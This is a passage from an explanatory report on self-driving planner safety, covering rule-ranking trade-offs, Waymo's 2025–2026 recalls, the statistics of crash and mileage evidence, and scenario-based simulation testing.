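One of Censi and colleagues' own experiments is more troubling. While a car is travelling at 9.5 metres per second, the researchers feed its planner false data showing two vehicles appearing 12 metres ahead, one in each lane, both moving slowly towards it. They limit braking to 3.5 metres per second squared, so a crash is unavoidable, but swerving into the opposite lane would give the car more room to slow down. If the rulebook treats all collisions alike, the planner swerves. If it ranks collisions that are the car's fault above those that others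 cause, the car stays in its lane and hits the wrong-way vehicle at a higher speed.

The difference in speed is small here, but the same ranking would apply even if swerving caused a scratch and staying in lane caused a death. A rule about injuries would have to rank above both collision rules to prevent that.

Wongpiromsarn's version reduces the problem with thresholds. It also allows for the fact that a planner has to choose before it knows what others will do, so each trajectory has a range of possible violations. The planner summarises that range with a risk measure ρ, subtracts a threshold γ and counts only the excess:

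r_risk = max(ρ − γ, 0)

Suppose a car is behind a slow lorry on a motorway, next to a lane closed off with cones. Staying behind the lorry carries a collision risk of 3 in a million, and driving between the cones appears to carry a risk of 1 in a million. If the planner ranks its rules strictly, with collision avoidance first, it drives the car through the cones. If it counts any collision risk below a threshold of 10 in a million as zero, the two options tie on collisions, and the car stays where it is because of the rule against entering closed lanes. Someone has to choose the threshold, and if it is too high, the planner will ignore real danger.

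Which trajectory a planner prefers can also depend on how it measures risk. Suppose one trajectory causes 100 units of harm 1% of the time and none otherwise, while another always causes 2. The first has the lower expected harm, at 1 unit, but the second is much better under conditional value at risk, which here is the average harm in the worst 1% of outcomes. Wongpiromsarn's method lets engineers choose a different measure for each rule.

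The right order of priorities can also depend on the situation. *ScenicRules* (2026), a set of tests for planners with ranked rules, gives the example of an ambulance on duty, which may put progress above road rules and drive against the traffic. It also describes a program that starts with a default order and swaps priorities to match people's judgements of which trajectories are better. A planner that changes its order to suit the situation can choose the wrong one if it misidentifies the situation.

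### Waymo's recalls

Five recalls that Waymo filed between December 2025 and November 2026 give unusually public examples of these faults. In a recall of a driverless car, the company reports a safety defect to NHTSA and usually fixes it with new software rather than in a garage.

| Recall | Filed | Vehicles | Ranking or recognition? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25E084, school buses | December 2025 | 3,067 | Ranking, triggered by a change in prediction |
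| 26E026, flooded roads | May 2026 | 3,791 | Not stated, but the car detected the water |
| 26E035, freeway construction zones | June 2026 | 3,871 | Recognition in Phoenix, unclear near San Francisco |
| 26E086, closed freeway lanes | November 2026 | 4,488 | Recognition at least in part |
| Police hand signals | November 2026 | 4,488 | Unclear |

Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, gives 4,488 vehicles for each of the November recalls, apparently the whole driverless fleet. Some early reports gave 3,871, but that is the figure from June.

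### School buses

American drivers generally have to stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and stop arm out, because children may be crossing. In autumn 2025, some Waymo cars stopped or slowed for such buses and then drove on too early. Waymo explains why in its defect report to NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025).

The cars have features to stop them from blocking priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. These features had not caused the problem until a software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the system predicted other road users' intentions. With the new predictions, the system sometimes calculated that a car waiting for a school bus was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle. The planner then moved the car to clear the road.

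The prediction change triggered the failure, but the ranking made it dangerous. Even a car that really is in the bus's way should stay put while children may be crossing. If stopping for the bus had ranked strictly above making way for it, the car would have stayed stopped despite the same prediction. Waymo's remedy changes the ranking so that the system no longer puts making way above staying stationary.

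The fault also shows why engineers need to test the whole planner after changing one part. A test of the prediction software alone might have shown an improvement, because the harm came from how the planner used the predictions.

Waymo dates the first known case to 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 mph and then passed a bus whose stop arm was still out. Engineers found the cause in October, and all affected cars received a fix between 5 and 17 November. Waymo knows of 12 related traffic citations and no collisions.

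In November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query, an investigation into whether a remedy has worked, covering nearly 3,000 cars. Most of the violations happened after Waymo said it had deployed the fix, according to a Reuters report carried by Claims Journal, *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026).

The fix may still have reduced the rate of violations. The faulty software was in wide use for about two months, and roughly ten months of school have passed since the fix. If the cars met the same number of buses each month, the fix would have had to cut the rate by more than 80% for most violations to have happened before it. The fleet has also grown, so the cars have probably met more buses each month since then.

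The later violations may also have a different cause. The recall concerned cars that stopped or began to stop and then moved off. In an earlier information request, NHTSA also asked about cars that pass a bus as it prepares to load children, or at any time while the stop arm is out. A car that never recognised the bus's signals would count under that broader definition, and a change in ranking would not prevent the violation. To find out whether the fix failed, investigators would need to separate the two kinds of violation and compare the number of each with the number of school buses the cars met.

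### Flooded roads

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph limit. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that might be too deep to drive through, slowed down and kept going. More generally, Waymo describes the defect as slowing without stopping on higher-speed roads.

A weighted sum can easily produce this kind of behaviour. Suppose a planner chooses its speed v by minimising

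J = A v² + B (V − v)²

where V is the normal speed for the road, A is the weight on entering the water fast and B is the weight on holding up traffic. The lowest cost is at v = BV ÷ (A + B). If A is three times B, a car on a 40 mph road enters the water at 10 mph. Making A larger lowers the speed further, but the car never stops completely while B is above zero. Under a strict order with "do not enter deep water" at the top, it would stop.

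Waymo does not explain in the filing whether its planner made such a compromise. The system may instead have classified the water as probably shallow, which would be a recognition error. The word "potentially" in the filing is consistent with that explanation. Stopping on a fast road risks a rear-end crash, so slowing for a puddle and driving through it is often right.

The interim remedy doesn't settle the question either, because it left the planner's response to water unchanged. On the day of the incident, Waymo used weather controls and map changes to restrict when and where its cars could drive. These restrictions reduce the number of floods the cars encounter, but a car could still drive into water from a burst main on a dry day. In a letter about the recall, NHTSA said Waymo was still developing the final remedy and told it to submit an amended report once the remedy was ready.

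### Freeway construction zones, April to June 2026

Six Waymo cars entered freeway construction zones in Phoenix in April 2026, one on the 11th and five on the 19th. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the cars drove past signs closing the ramps because they did not recognise them. The closures were planned in advance, so better roadworks data could have helped even if the cameras missed the signs. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how it identified and responded to closures.

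On 18 May, seven cars near San Francisco drove between the cones that marked a lane closure and into freeway roadworks. Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day, this time until it had found and dealt with the root causes.

The reason for these seven entries is less clear. In the 2 July version of the filing, Waymo says that the system wrongly prioritised avoiding other freeway hazards "and/or" failed to recognise the construction zone, so it is unclear how many of the cars recognised the closure and drove in anyway. Transport Topics' *Waymo Recalls Robotaxis Over Driving Through Work Zones*, which reports on the June filing, describes all 13 entries in Phoenix and San Francisco as failures to recognise construction zones, but adds that the San Francisco cars gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards.

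If the ranking was to blame, reversing it would be a poor remedy, because a car should enter a closed lane if that is the only way to avoid a serious crash and nobody is working there. The planner needs to distinguish such an emergency from a hazard it could handle by braking, as the threshold in the lorry example does. It also has to count possible workers behind the cones as a collision risk, even before the sensors detect them.

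Waymo's Safety Board decided on a recall on 8 June. The new software recognises construction zones better, gives them more weight relative to other hazards and slows the car when it may be in one. Slowing down limits the harm if the car misjudges whether it is in a zone or how much weight to give it. Waymo also made it easier for remote staff to help a car that has entered a zone. It began installing the software on 16 June, started to return to freeways on 25 June and had updated all its driverless vehicles by 29 June.

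### Closed freeway lanes, October and November 2026

Waymo cars drove into closed freeway lanes eight more times between 1 October and 6 November. On 6 November, Waymo updated its software to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes", according to *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026). Three days later, three cars entered lanes that construction crews had closed with cones on US Route 101 near Burlingame.

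The next day another Waymo car tried to get past a traffic break, a rolling police block, on Highway 280 in San Francisco. Rivers reports that the car briefly drove onto the shoulder before the police blocked its way.

Passing a slow vehicle on a freeway is normally sensible, so the system has to recognise that the police vehicles are driving slowly on purpose. It then has to rank staying behind them above making progress. The published accounts do not show which step failed. The June update had improved the response to emergency vehicles when a car detected that it might be in a construction zone, but a traffic break can happen on an open road.

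California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, effective 11 November. Waymo then paused freeway service nationwide and filed recall 26E086 on 19 November. Wilkins quotes the defect as "improperly recognizing and failing to avoid" closed lanes. This wording suggests a recognition problem, but leaves unclear whether the planner would have avoided the lanes if it had recognised the closures in time.

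The repeat incidents suggest that the June remedy was incomplete, but they may have had a different cause. The June recall covered only Waymo's fifth-generation system, while the November one also covers the sixth. The cones, signs and traffic may have differed too. Replaying the autumn recordings with the closures correctly marked would help to identify the cause. If the planner then stayed out, recognition was at fault, but if it still drove in, the ranking needs more work.

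On 30 November, Rivers reported that Waymo was still working on a final remedy for 26E086. The interim remedy was to keep the cars off freeways.

### What Waymo and the regulator say about the danger

Waymo says the closed-lane incidents caused no collisions or injuries. It calls the recalls voluntary and a standard part of refining its system, and says its cars reduce injuries compared with human drivers. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that Waymo is working with the state to resume freeway service and will continue testing on highways with a trained specialist in the car.

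The DMV judged the same record an "imminent hazard to public safety". Its spokesperson, Jonathan Groveman, said in KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’: California DMV Restricts Waymo Freeway Operations* that cars kept entering zones where workers and equipment were present, even after the restrictions and corrections that followed the May incidents. The DMV's freeway restriction will stay in place until Waymo shows it has taken effective corrective action.

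The lack of collisions is good news but limited evidence of how dangerous each entry was. Waymo reported 13 entries in the spring and 11 in the autumn. Even if all 24 were independent, zero collisions would be statistically compatible with a true collision risk of about 12% per entry. Overall crash rates do not resolve the DMV's concern either, because they average over all driving, very little of which takes place beside people working in a closed lane. The DMV also had reason to act before a collision, since two rounds of corrections had not stopped the entries.

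### Police hand signals

Waymo's other recall of 19 November concerns junctions where police officers or other emergency staff direct traffic by hand. According to Claims Journal, it came after a collision in which a Waymo car had obeyed an officer's directions, but something then briefly blocked the officer from view. Rivers describes the defect as a failure to stay stopped for hand signals.

A police officer's signal normally overrides the traffic light, so a planner needs a different order of rules while an officer is directing traffic. Suppose an officer holds up a hand to stop a car at a green light, and a passing van then hides the officer from the car's sensors. If the software discards the instruction at that point, the green light becomes the highest-priority signal again and the car moves off. The software would be applying the correct ranking for an ordinary junction because it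 had kept no record that an officer was directing traffic.

The system could instead have remembered the instruction but given it too little priority once the officer was out of sight. The published description fits both explanations. Waymo completed the software update on 6 November, nearly two weeks before it filed the recall.

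## What miles driven can and cannot prove

Waymo's 24 entries into closed lanes without a collision were too few to rule out a fairly high risk. Likewise, a fleet that has driven a long way without a fatal crash may be very safe or may have been lucky. Luck becomes a less plausible explanation the more miles the fleet drives without a fatal crash.

### Miles without a failure

Suppose a self-driving car has a probability F of a fatal crash in any given mile. The probability of driving n miles without one is (1 − F)ⁿ. To show with 95% confidence that the true rate is below F, a developer needs enough miles that a car with rate F would complete them without a fatal crash only 5% of the time:

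(1 − F)ⁿ = 0.05, so n = ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − F) ≈ 3 ÷ F

In the 2016 RAND Corporation report *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock applied this formula to the American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles and got 275 million miles. A test fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 mph would need 12.5 years to cover that distance.

NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities* gives the latest official rate, 1.02 for the first half of 2026. That raises the requirement to 294 million miles, because it takes more miles to show that a car beats a lower human death rate. The requirement varies slightly by source. NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic* (2026) gives a rate of 1.10 for the whole of 2025, which requires 272 million miles. The National Safety Council's *Traffic Fatalities Down Slightly in First Half of 2026* gives 1.12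 for the first half of 2026, which requires 267 million. Driverless Future argues that Kalra and Paddock should have counted fatal crashes instead of deaths, and calculates 291 million.

These are minimum figures, because they assume that no fatal crash happens at all. If one does, the developer needs more miles to support the same claim. At the rate of 1.02:

| Fatal crashes so far | Miles needed for 95% confidence |
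|---|---|
| 0 | 294 million |
| 1 | 465 million |
| 2 | 617 million |
| 3 | 760 million |

A small improvement on human drivers is much harder to prove. Kalra and Paddock calculate that a fleet whose death rate is 20% below the human rate must drive 11 billion miles to have an 80% chance of showing that it is better. With the 2026 human death rate, the figure is about 12 billion. Waymo drove roughly 92 million miles in its four main areas in the first half of 2026, and at that pace 12 billion miles would take 66 years.

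The formula behind the 11 billion miles is unreliable when the improvement is large. For a death rate 80% lower, it gives 189 million miles, which is less than the 294 million needed even with no deaths. The formula uses the normal distribution, which Kalra and Paddock recommend only when more than 30 failures are expected. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) criticises this approximation, which Mobileye and Volvo also used, and proposes a method for zero to ten fatal crashes. An exact calculation for the fleet with 80% fewer deaths gives about 617 million miles, over which the fleet would have an 87% chance of two fatal crashes or fewer.

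Kalra and Paddock's RAND report concluded that developers could not demonstrate safety through miles driven before release. That is still true, but a large commercial fleet can collect the necessary miles afterwards. Ladkin (2025), in a mailing-list discussion titled *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, points to two aerospace papers that made the same basic argument more than two decades before the RAND report.

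### What a software update does to the evidence

The formula assumes that F is the same in every mile, but a software update can change it. Suppose a fleet drives 294 million miles without a fatal crash, using 20 software releases for 14.7 million miles each. The latest release's miles alone show only that its death rate is below about 20 per 100 million miles, or 20 times the human rate.

Miles driven before a software update are still some evidence of the car's safety after it, since most of the software usually stays the same. But nobody can calculate how strong that evidence is without knowing what the update did. An update to one part of the software can cause a new failure elsewhere, as when a change to prediction led Waymo's cars to drive past stopped school buses.

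Waymo combines the miles from all its software releases, as researchers commonly do in studies of safety features such as automatic emergency braking. It argues that splitting the data would leave too little for each release, and that recent miles dominate anyway because the fleet has grown. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) gives Waymo's total in four metropolitan areas as 170.7 million miles at the end of 2025. By June 2026, the total for those areas was 262.7 million, so about 35% of the miles were driven in 2026.

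A fleet this size would reveal a large change in the rate of common crashes fairly quickly. Waymo's cars have about 0.67 crashes involving an injury per million miles. At 3.5 million miles a week, the fleet would have nine or ten such crashes in four weeks. If an update doubled the rate, there would be about 19, enough to raise suspicion. But four weeks of driving would reveal almost nothing about whether the update had doubled the death rate.

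### What Waymo's miles show

Through June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million rider-only miles, meaning miles on public roads with no human driver in the vehicle. In its published comparison, Waymo compares all its crashes, regardless of fault, with an estimate of how many average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas.

The table covers crashes in which anyone was hurt. The ranges in the last column are 95% intervals calculated from Waymo's counts. They reflect chance variation in those counts but not uncertainty in the human figure.

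| Type of injury crash | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All types | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79–85% |
| With another vehicle at a junction | 404 | 15 | 96% | 94–98% |
| One vehicle runs into the back of another | 169 | 88 | 48% | 36–58% |
| Sideways contact with another vehicle | 68 | 12 | 82% | 69–91% |
| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% | 84–97% |
| Cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% | 74–94% |
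| Motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | 82% | 63–92% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | 97% | 90–100% |

Junctions account for 39% of the injury crashes expected with human drivers but only 8% of Waymo's. An earlier peer-reviewed study, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), covered 56.7 million miles and also found the largest reduction at junctions.

This is the best evidence so far that a planner can handle junctions, but it reflects the whole system rather than the planner alone. Waymo's cars also have sensors that cover every direction, and the counts can't show how much of the benefit comes from those sensors and how much from good gap acceptance. They also don't separate roundabouts or unprotected left turns from other junctions. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) treats turns across oncoming traffic as a separate type, but it compares only the mix of crashes,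 not their rates.

Waymo has shown no clear improvement in head-on crashes. Its cars were in 9 in which an airbag deployed, against 13 expected, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

#### An independent check

*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) compared Waymo's cars with human drivers for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that American car insurers fund. The study covers 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. Waymo's rate of crashes serious enough to report to the police was 68% lower than the human rate, with a 95% range of 60 to 75%.

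Teoh and colleagues found a 61% reduction, with a range of 41 to 74%, in side-on and angled crashes, the types most typical of junctions. That is well below Waymo's 96%, but the two figures measure different things, because Teoh and colleagues included crashes that only damaged property and did not limit the count to junctions.

Waymo's cars ran into the back of another vehicle 91% less often than human drivers did. Other vehicles ran into the back of Waymo's cars 40% less often than they did with human-driven cars, but the uncertainty range for that figure includes no difference. In most of Waymo's remaining rear-end crashes, therefore, another driver probably hit the Waymo car. The planner could still have contributed to some of these crashes, because braking for a hazard that isn't there can cause a car to be hit from behind.

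### How the human benchmark is built

To estimate how many crashes human drivers would have had, Waymo starts with police records for the counties where its cars drive. It keeps only passenger vehicles and excludes freeways, then divides the number of vehicles in crashes by the miles all such vehicles drove.

A comparison with human drivers should count the vehicles in crashes rather than the crashes, because a self-driving fleet normally supplies only one of the vehicles in a crash. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, there has been one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has had one in 100. In 2022, the United States had 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles driven, but 3.3 vehicles were involved in such crashes per million miles. Comparing a fleet's rate with the lower figure would make the fleet look much worse than it is.

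The next step is to adjust for where the cars drive. Suppose human drivers have 6 crashes per million miles in a city's centre and 2 in its suburbs, and do a quarter of their driving in the centre. Their average is 3. The benchmark for a robotaxi that does three-quarters of its driving in the centre should be 5. If the robotaxi also has 3 crashes per million miles, it has 40% fewer than human drivers would have on the same mix of streets, even though the city-wide averages are equal.

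Finally, Waymo divides the reported injury crash rate by 0.68 to account for the 32% of injury crashes that NHTSA estimates are never reported to police.

Teoh and colleagues accounted for under-reporting without adjusting the human records. They read descriptions of 736 crashes involving Waymo and other companies and, ignoring the cost of the sensors, judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one. They considered only 22% clearly or possibly worth reporting. These judgements are subjective, but they fit the available evidence, since police were involved in 68% of the crashes judged reportable and 16% of those judged not.

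The two human benchmarks for injury crashes, per million miles, agree closely in some cities and not in others:

| | Waymo's cars | Waymo's benchmark | Benchmark of Teoh and colleagues | The same, divided by 0.68 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 0.56 | 1.95 | 1.33 | 1.96 |
| Los Angeles | 0.86 | 2.49 | 1.73 | 2.54 |
| Austin | 0.52 | 3.25 | 1.42 | 2.09 |
| San Francisco | 0.67 | 6.71 | 1.27 | 1.87 |

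After the correction for under-reporting, Waymo's benchmarks for Phoenix and Los Angeles are almost identical to those of Teoh and colleagues. Waymo's benchmark for San Francisco is still 3.6 times as high as theirs, probably because they used the whole urban area, while Waymo gives more weight to the dense districts where its cars spend most of their time.

Waymo's approach is fairer in principle, but it makes the result for San Francisco depend heavily on the weighting. Waymo's cars have 90% fewer injury crashes there than Waymo's benchmark, but 64% fewer than the corrected figure in the last column. Against the corrected figures, the reduction is between 64 and 75% in all four cities, so the improvement is large either way, though the headline figure of 82% may be somewhat too high.

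### Objections to the comparison

Some differences in driving conditions remain. Waymo cannot adjust for time of day, because the human mileage data are annual averages. Nearly half of its reportable crashes in the IIHS study happened on roads with a speed limit of 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of the human crashes. These are shares of crashes, not miles, but they suggest that Waymo's cars did more of their driving on slow streets, where a crash is less likely to injure anyone. But 41% of Waymo's crashes happened in the dark, compared with 27% of the human crashes, and Waymo notes that crash rates are generally higher late at night.

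The correction for under-reporting is a national estimate, and the true figure may vary by city. Without it, Waymo's overall reduction in injury crashes would fall from 82% to about 74%. Two other measures Waymo reports show a reduction even without such a correction. Crashes in which any vehicle's airbag deployed were 82% lower, and crashes that killed or seriously injured someone were 95% lower.

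Waymo's cars are also newer than the average car and may have better brakes and other safety equipment, but vehicle age explains very little of the difference in insurance claims. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* reports the results of a study by Swiss Re and Waymo covering 25.3 million miles. Property damage claims for Waymo's cars were 88% lower than for all human-driven cars and 86% lower than for recent models. For injury claims, the reductions were 92% and 90%.

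Empty cars are another source of bias. In 31 of Waymo's 64 reportable crashes in the IIHS study, nobody was in the Waymo car, so fewer people could be hurt. Teoh and colleagues accept that this lowers the injury rate, but say that having fewer people at risk may be a real benefit. The airbag figures largely avoid the problem because Waymo's airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in the car.

#### Is the average driver the right standard?

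Streetsblog USA's *report waymo surpasses the way too low human driver safety bar* (2026) objects that the human average is too low a bar because it includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone. Waymo replies that comparing its cars with this average shows what difference they make on today's roads, and that nobody records how many miles sober, attentive people drive.

If impaired and distracted drivers caused half of all injury crashes while driving very few of the miles, excluding them would roughly halve Waymo's benchmark, from 3.77 to about 1.9 injury crashes per million miles. Waymo's rate of 0.67 would still be about 64% lower.

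Koopman objects more broadly in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* that a good average can hide concentrated risks, such as negligent driving in one kind of situation or a shift of danger from one group of people to another. Waymo's entries into closed lanes are an example of a concentrated risk.

#### Who did the counting

Waymo's employees designed the company's main comparison, and its methods can change. Waymo (2025) publishes release notes for each revision and older versions of the data. The crash reports are public, so outsiders can repeat the calculation, and journals have peer-reviewed the methods. The IIHS study provides independent support. In *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), IIHS president David Harkey says the cars are safer than human drivers "on a limited scale".

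However, both comparisons use Waymo's own count of its miles. If the company had overstated them by 10%, its true crash rates would be 10% higher, which would hardly affect the conclusion. Still, an independent check on the mileage would be easy to require.

### Freeways and deaths

None of these results covers freeways. Waymo says it has too few freeway miles for a separate comparison, and the cars in the IIHS study did not drive on freeways without a human driver. The 96% reduction at junctions is little evidence of how well the cars would stop for a stationary lorry at 70 mph. The comparison also doesn't list freeway mileage separately, so it can't be used to calculate a rate per mile for the 24 closed-lane entries.

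Driving enough freeway miles will take time, especially while Waymo's freeway service is suspended. If human drivers have half as many deaths per mile on freeways as on American roads overall, a fleet would need to drive nearly 590 million freeway miles without a fatal crash to show that it is safer than human drivers there.

Evidence on deaths is also limited for city streets. Waymo's 271.3 million miles are close to the 294 million in the basic calculation, but the national death rate is the wrong benchmark for them because it includes freeways and rural roads. It also counts people killed, while the fleet comparison counts vehicles in fatal crashes.

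IIHS data show that human drivers in Waymo's areas were in 4,895 fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, or 2.2 per 100 million miles. At that rate, Waymo's cars would have been in about 1.1 fatal crashes, on average, over the study's 50 million miles. They were in none, but a fleet as dangerous as human drivers would have a one-in-three chance of the same result.

At the same rate, 271.3 million miles would produce about six fatal crashes. Waymo does not report fatal crashes separately, but its percentages imply three crashes that killed or seriously injured someone, compared with 58 expected. So probably between zero and three crashes were fatal, unless there was another for which Waymo could not obtain a police report. Of those possible totals, only zero or one would be significantly fewer than six. Waymo says it will publish a comparison of deaths once it has enough miles to expect a clear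 answer.

The large fall in serious injuries makes a fall in deaths likely, but it doesn't show how large the fall in deaths is. A system could prevent most serious crashes and still have a rare kind of failure that is unusually deadly.

### What other companies disclose

American crash data on self-driving cars come mainly from NHTSA's Standing General Order, which since 2021 has required companies to report crashes involving automation at level 2 or above. For driverless systems, the order originally covered any physical contact that caused or might have caused damage. Since 16 June 2025, it has used damage thresholds closer to those for police reports. A drop in the number of reports after that date may therefore result only from the rule change.

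The reports need a lot of cleaning. Teoh and colleagues reduced 1,692 records to 977 separate incidents, because companies had filed updates and contractors had filed duplicates. They then removed incidents such as a parking gate arm hitting a car. Many descriptions also had passages blacked out.

The biggest gap is that the order does not require companies to report their mileage. The table shows what this leaves for three driverless developers, including crashes with a supervising human in the car:

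| Company | Crashes in the IIHS sample, 2021–2024 | Possibly serious enough to report to police | Mileage detailed enough to calculate a rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 488 | 89 | Yes, for driverless operation |
| Cruise | 141 | 50 | No |
| Zoox | 53 | 10 | No |

Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, had far fewer crashes than Waymo, but whether that is a good record depends on how far its cars drove. The same number of crashes would be poor over 1 million miles and good over 50 million. The share of crashes that are serious is not much help in judging safety either, because a company that prevents minor crashes will have a higher share of serious ones even if it has no more of them per mile.

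*Where ADS Crashes Differ* works around the missing mileage by comparing each crash type's share of the total with its share of human drivers' crashes. This method can include every company that files reports, but it cannot show which company is safest. Two companies with the same mix of crashes look the same even if one has ten times as many crashes per mile.

Most of the evidence on Tesla comes from supervised driving. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes that most level 2 crash reports come from Tesla, and attributes this more to the size of its fleet than to a higher risk per mile. These reports, like Tesla's own lane-change statistics, cover the software and a supervising human together, so comparing them with Waymo's rider-only miles could overstate or understate the safety of Tesla's software.

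NHTSA's order does not cover Baidu's Apollo Go service in China. A fair comparison with Waymo would need crash counts that use the same definition, the number of driverless miles, and a benchmark from human drivers in the same Chinese cities.

### Disengagements and near misses

Developers cannot wait for hundreds of millions of miles before every decision, so they look for events that happen more often than crashes. Kalra and Paddock's formula requires about 96 events to estimate any rate to within 20%. Observing that many deaths at the human rate would take 8.8 billion miles, compared with 96,000 miles for an event that happens once every 1,000 miles.

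The oldest substitute is the disengagement, when a test driver takes over or the system hands back control. Developers can find faults by working out what the car would have done each time without the driver. The raw count of disengagements is much less useful as a measure of safety.

A car with fewer disengagements can be more dangerous, because some disengagements are more likely than others to have prevented a crash. If car A has ten disengagements in 100,000 miles and one in 20 prevents a crash, it would crash once in 200,000 miles without its test driver. If car B has only two in the same distance but half of them prevent a crash, it would crash once in 100,000 miles, twice as often as A. The count also depends on how nervous the test drivers are and which roads the company chooses, and a company can lower it by telling drivers to wait longer before they step in. There is little evidence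 that disengagement rates predict crashes once the test driver is removed, and a driverless fleet no longer has disengagements in the same form.

Near misses are better supported as a measure of risk, at least for comparing roads. *From Lagging to Leading* (2026) tests whether hard braking identifies dangerous stretches. At one site on a Californian freeway, traffic joins from one ramp and leaves by another within 100 metres. Drivers there brake hard more than 70 times as often as on the average freeway in the state, and the site has had more than 80 crashes in ten years. With about eight crashes a year, it would take months to notice the problem from crashes alone, but hard braking could reveal it much sooner.

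That result concerns different places with mostly human drivers. To use hard braking to compare planners, researchers would also have to show that each planner has a similar number of crashes per hard stop. There is good reason to doubt this, because a planner that reacts quickly to a child stepping into the road will brake hard and avoid a crash, while one that never predicts the danger may record no hard stops before it hits someone. Similarly, a car that fails to recognise a closed lane may drive in between the cones without braking.

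## Scenario and simulation tests

Dangerous situations are rare on public roads, and waiting for them to occur would put passengers at risk. Engineers therefore recreate them as scenarios and test the planner in them, mostly in simulation and sometimes on a test track.

### From a description to a single run

Engineers build a scenario in three steps. A functional scenario describes the situation in words, and a logical scenario expresses it as parameters with ranges. A concrete scenario gives each parameter one value, which defines a single run.

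For a motorway cut-in, the functional scenario might be "a slower car in the next lane moves in front of the self-driving car on a straight, dry road". The next two steps could look like this:

| Parameter | Logical scenario | Concrete scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Self-driving car's speed | 22–36 m/s | 30 m/s |
| Other car's speed | 15–36 m/s | 20 m/s |
| Gap when the other car starts to move over | 5–80 m | 25 m |
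| Other car's sideways speed | 0.5–1.5 m/s | 1 m/s |

In the concrete run, the gap shrinks by 10 metres every second. Suppose the other car starts 0.8 metres from the lane line, and planner A reacts only when that car reaches the line. The brakes need another 0.3 seconds to take hold, which leaves 14 metres, so the self-driving car has to brake at 10² ÷ (2 × 14) = 3.6 metres per second squared. Planner B reacts to the drift after 0.4 seconds, so it has 18 metres left once the brakes take hold and needs only 2.8 metres per second squared.

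Both planners avoid the crash easily when the gap starts at 25 metres. If it starts at 15 metres, planner A needs 12.5 metres per second squared, which is more than the tyres can deliver, while planner B needs 6.3. A tester who tried only the 25-metre run would have rated the two about equal.

Recorded traffic can help to choose the runs. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, extracted 11,701 cut-ins from a public dataset of city driving. They grade each combination of gap and relative speed by the gentlest braking that would avoid a collision, and set the boundaries by how hard human drivers braked. With a closing speed of 10 metres per second, their boundaries give:

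| Grade | Braking needed (m/s²) | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Trivial | Up to 0.27 | Over 185 m |
| Low risk | 0.27–1.96 | 26–185 m |
| Medium risk | 1.96–4.41 | 11–26 m |
| High risk | 4.41–7.06 | 7–11 m |
| Infeasible | Over 7.06 | Under 7 m |

They drop the trivial and infeasible cases and sample the high-risk ones most densely. A motorway test would need boundaries from motorway recordings. It would also need more parameters, because the other car holds its speed in this scenario. Sampling the existing ranges more finely would not cover a driver who cuts in and then brakes for a queue.

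### Coverage of an open list

Trying ten values for each of the four cut-in parameters takes 10,000 runs. Adding road grip, the other driver's braking and the distance to a lorry behind raises that to 10 million. At 15 seconds each, those runs contain nearly five years of driving. Many computers running in parallel could simulate that much, but it would cover only one scenario.

The method in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) needs far fewer runs because it assumes that a car which passes one case will probably pass similar ones. A pass on a harder case counts for a smaller region of similar cases. Once these regions cover the scenario's whole range of cases, the researchers conclude, with a stated level of confidence (95% in their tests), that the car can handle the scenario.

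That assumption fails if faults occur only under narrow ranges of conditions. Liu and colleagues themselves found that Autoware, the open-source driving system, got stuck in a small roundabout only when it and an entering car were in particular positions relative to each other.

Coverage can also refer to the list of scenarios. Liu and colleagues chose 14 driving tasks to match crash types that made up 63.3% of all reported crashes in one Michigan county in 2021. A car that passes all 14 could still fail in most of the situations that lead to those types of crash, because a single type can have different causes. For example, a rear-end crash can happen when the driver ahead brakes for a red light or for a mattress in the road.

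Engineers can estimate how likely the next situation is to be new, although nobody can calculate what share of all possible situations a list contains. The Good–Turing estimate of this likelihood is the number of types seen exactly once divided by the number of observations. If a team sorts 10,000 unusual events from its fleet into types, and 40 types occur only once, the chance that the next event belongs to no known type is about 40 ÷ 10,000, or 0.4%. A fleet that records 2,000 such events a day should expect about eight a day that fit no known type.

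The estimate assumes that future traffic resembles past traffic, so it fails when the fleet moves to a new kind of road. It also depends on how finely the team sorts events, and it doesn't predict how dangerous new events will be.

Ordinary situations are worth testing as well as rare ones. Liu and colleagues cite a study in which more than 90% of self-driving car crashes involved no unusual road conditions or dangerous behaviour beforehand.

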